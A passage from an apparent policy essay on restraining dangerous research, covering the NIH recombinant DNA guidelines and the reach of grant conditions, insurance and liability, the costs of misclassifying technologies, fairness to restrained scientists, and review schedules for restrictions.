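States can ignore most of these instruments, so restraining states takes an agreement and some way of checking that they comply. The treaty on chemical weapons has an inspectorate, which Sandberg considers fairly effective, while the treaty on biological weapons has none. Inspections make cheating harder to hide, which gives other states less reason to build the weapon as a precaution, but they don't stop every violation. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, and investigators later found reasonable grounds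 to believe that its air force had used sarin in 2017.

### How far a grant condition can reach

American rules on genetic engineering show how a funder can influence research that it doesn't pay for. The Asilomar meeting of February 1975 ended the scientists' moratorium on recombinant DNA research, and the NIH turned the meeting's recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. The first version was binding only on research the NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

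Other agencies soon adopted the rules. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* describes how the NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, persuaded President Ford to set up a committee of the departments involved. Its members agreed to require the researchers they funded to follow the rules.

The condition also came to cover privately funded research. NIH (2002) reminded scientists that a privately funded project must follow the guidelines if it takes place at an organisation with any NIH support for recombinant DNA research. After a violation, NIH can suspend or end the organisation's grants for such work, or require it to seek approval for every project of this type (NIH, *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*).

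Suppose a donor offers a university $2 million for a project that would break the conditions on its $100 million in NIH grants. A 2% chance of losing those grants is an expected loss of $2 million, which cancels out the donation. A funder that sets conditions on its grants can therefore deter work that somebody else is willing to pay for, which makes a grant condition much stronger than a refusal to fund the work.

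An organisation without NIH money had no such reason to comply. Bills to extend the rules to private industry failed in Congress, though many companies followed the rules voluntarily. Some local governments made their own rules. Time's *Doomsday* reports that Harvard and MIT paused some of their more hazardous experiments at the request of the Cambridge city council while eight citizens studied the issue. The council then let the work resume under standards slightly stricter than the NIH's.

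The gap soon became important. In 1976, the year of the guidelines, a venture capitalist and a biochemist founded Genentech to make drugs with recombinant DNA. Within a few years the field was attracting investors who did not need grants.

The guidelines are a better precedent for safety rules than for bans. Most scientists could continue their work under them, so universities lost little by complying. A condition that forbade the work altogether would give researchers and donors much more reason to move it to a company.

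The 2026 policy on dangerous biological research uses the same leverage and adds checks. Researchers must declare in writing whether their work could be dangerous, and a federal review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations each year. If it audited a full quarter at random, a scientist who falsely declared once a year that their work was not dangerous would have a 68% chance of being audited within four years. A violation can cost an institution its current federal funding and up to five years of future life sciences funding. Auditors still have to recognise dangerous work from a written description, and some scientists may honestly misjudge the danger of their own work.

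### Making researchers pay for the risk

Compulsory insurance would make a laboratory pay for its risks before anything went wrong. Suppose a laboratory has a one-in-a-million chance each year of releasing a virus that would do $10 trillion of damage. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be $10 million a year. A funder who thought the research was worth less than that would have to stop it or make it safer. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the laboratory and offer a discount for good safety practices.

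But no insurer could pay out $10 trillion. If the law required only $100 million of cover, the premium would be about $100 a year, too little to change what anyone did. Gans's model of liability has a similar limit. A government could charge a fee for the uninsured part of the risk, but officials would have to estimate that risk themselves, and experts can easily disagree by a factor of a hundred.

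Nuclear power is a mixed precedent for restricting a technology by requiring insurance. Since 1957, American law has required reactor operators to carry insurance but has also limited what they owe after an accident. The limit was meant to encourage companies to build reactors, so the law worked partly as a subsidy.

To hold anyone liable, courts also need to know who caused the damage. Scientists still disagree about how the covid pandemic began, and a laboratory that started a future one might never have to pay. Liability is therefore better suited to products with a known maker than to viruses. It is a poor substitute for the grant conditions and bans that can stop dangerous research before it causes harm.

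### What it costs to misclassify a technology

An analyst may mistakenly think that a profitable technology depends on a few funders. If those funders then withdraw, companies will continue the work, and the public will lose its influence over it and the open research that might have made it safer. Governments may also neglect defences because they believe they have prevented the threat. The mistake usually becomes clear within a few years, as investors appear and scientists leave universities for companies.

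The opposite mistake is to treat research as inevitable when only a few funders want it. A government may then pay for the research to avoid falling behind, and create a capability that nobody else would have developed. This mistake is harder to notice, because the technology's arrival seems to confirm that it was inevitable. But if nearly all the progress depended on one or two funders, and the rivals they feared had done little, it probably wasn't.

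Maas argues in his Verfassungsblog essay that people also explain away evidence of restraint. When a state abandons a technology, people assume the technology would never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. One of his examples is the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a nuclear weapon 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, which nobody built. Some abandoned projects were impractical or too expensive, but Maas thinks that in a few cases states gave up a technology because of its risks, their treaty commitments or public pressure.

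The cost of each mistake determines how sure an analyst needs to be. Let *f* be the chance that the research really does depend on a few funders. Attempting prevention is the better choice when

*f* × (cost of wrongly assuming it is inevitable) > (1 − *f*) × (cost of wrongly attempting prevention)

If those losses are 90 and 10, prevention is worth attempting whenever *f* is above 10%. If they are 40 and 60, *f* has to be above 60%. Mirror bacteria are closer to the first case, and mirror ribosomes, which may have medical uses, are closer to the second.

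Governments can also guard against both mistakes at once by withholding their own money, building defences, and requiring private developers to report their work.

### Is it fair to restrain the easiest targets?

Choosing restrictions by how well they work puts much of the burden on people who are easy to restrain. A scientist with a public grant may have to stop, while a company uses similar methods to make a profitable product and a secret military programme carries on. The rules on recombinant DNA had this problem in the 1970s, when they were binding on university scientists but not on industrial laboratories.

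Powerful groups can also use restrictions against weaker ones. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, which Sandberg attributes largely to lobbying by the dairy industry. If supporters of a ban stand to gain from it, their estimates of *H* deserve extra scrutiny.

The reply is that a restriction is meant to prevent harm, and restricting nobody for the sake of equality wouldn't prevent any. Under the formula, a field isn't worth restricting just because it is easy to restrain, since a harmless field has an *H* near zero. If a company's work is equally dangerous, that is a reason to extend the rule to the company. The 2026 American policy calls for a group of agencies to explore rules for privately funded research, which is at least a step in this direction.

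This reply is convincing only if the restriction works. If the research moves to companies or other countries, the scientists who obeyed the rule have lost their work and nobody is safer. An unfair rule can make this more likely, because researchers who reject the reasons for a rule try harder to get around it, as many stem cell scientists did.

Compensating the people who bear the burden therefore has a practical justification as well as a moral one. Funders can offer them money for safer work close to their old subject. Sandberg observes that scientists usually resist threatened cuts but welcome new funding, and that academic research follows money, perhaps too readily. Compensation doesn't fully answer the objection, because some people will still lose work they cared about for a danger they may not believe in. They should at least have a say in the rule, alongside people who have no stake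 in the field.

### When to review a restriction

Whether the technology appears is a poor test of a restriction. A rule that cuts the chance of a capability from 95% to 90% may be worth having, even though the capability will still appear nine times out of ten. A technology can also fail to appear because nobody wanted it, as may have happened with human cloning. A better test is to record estimates beforehand of when each technical milestone would arrive with and without the restriction, then compare them with what happens.

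The 2026 American policy requires a review at least every four years. That is too long where costs halve every two years, because the capability could cost a quarter as much by the next review. A reasonable schedule is to check costs, funders and investors once a year, and to repeat the whole classification at least as often as the cost halves. Frontier AI needs more frequent checks, because the cost of matching a given model falls much faster.

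Some events should reopen the decision immediately.

| Event | What may have changed | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| A company raises a large sum, or a buyer appears | investors now expect a profit | add licensing, liability or a statutory ban |
| Another funder takes over the work | Δ*p* is smaller than expected | approach that funder, or spend more on defences |
| A state starts a programme | other states may feel threatened | seek an agreement with inspections |
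| A precursor makes the last step cheap | many more people can pay for it | control inputs or restrict the next precursor |
| New evidence changes the estimate of harm | *H* is higher or lower | tighten, relax or lift the restriction |
| A defence comes into general use | further delay is worth less | consider lifting the restriction |

Regulators should be able to end a restriction as well as tighten it. The NIH began relaxing its recombinant DNA guidelines in the late 1970s, as scientists gathered evidence that most of the experiments were safer than they had feared. Scientists could gather that evidence because the guidelines let much of the research continue, which a complete ban would not have done.

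Better records of accidents would help too. NIH announced a draft biosafety policy in its *Request for Comment* (2026), and its *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026) lists a required template for reporting incidents and accidents. If institutions filled it in honestly, reviewers could base part of *H* on these reports and rely less on guesses.
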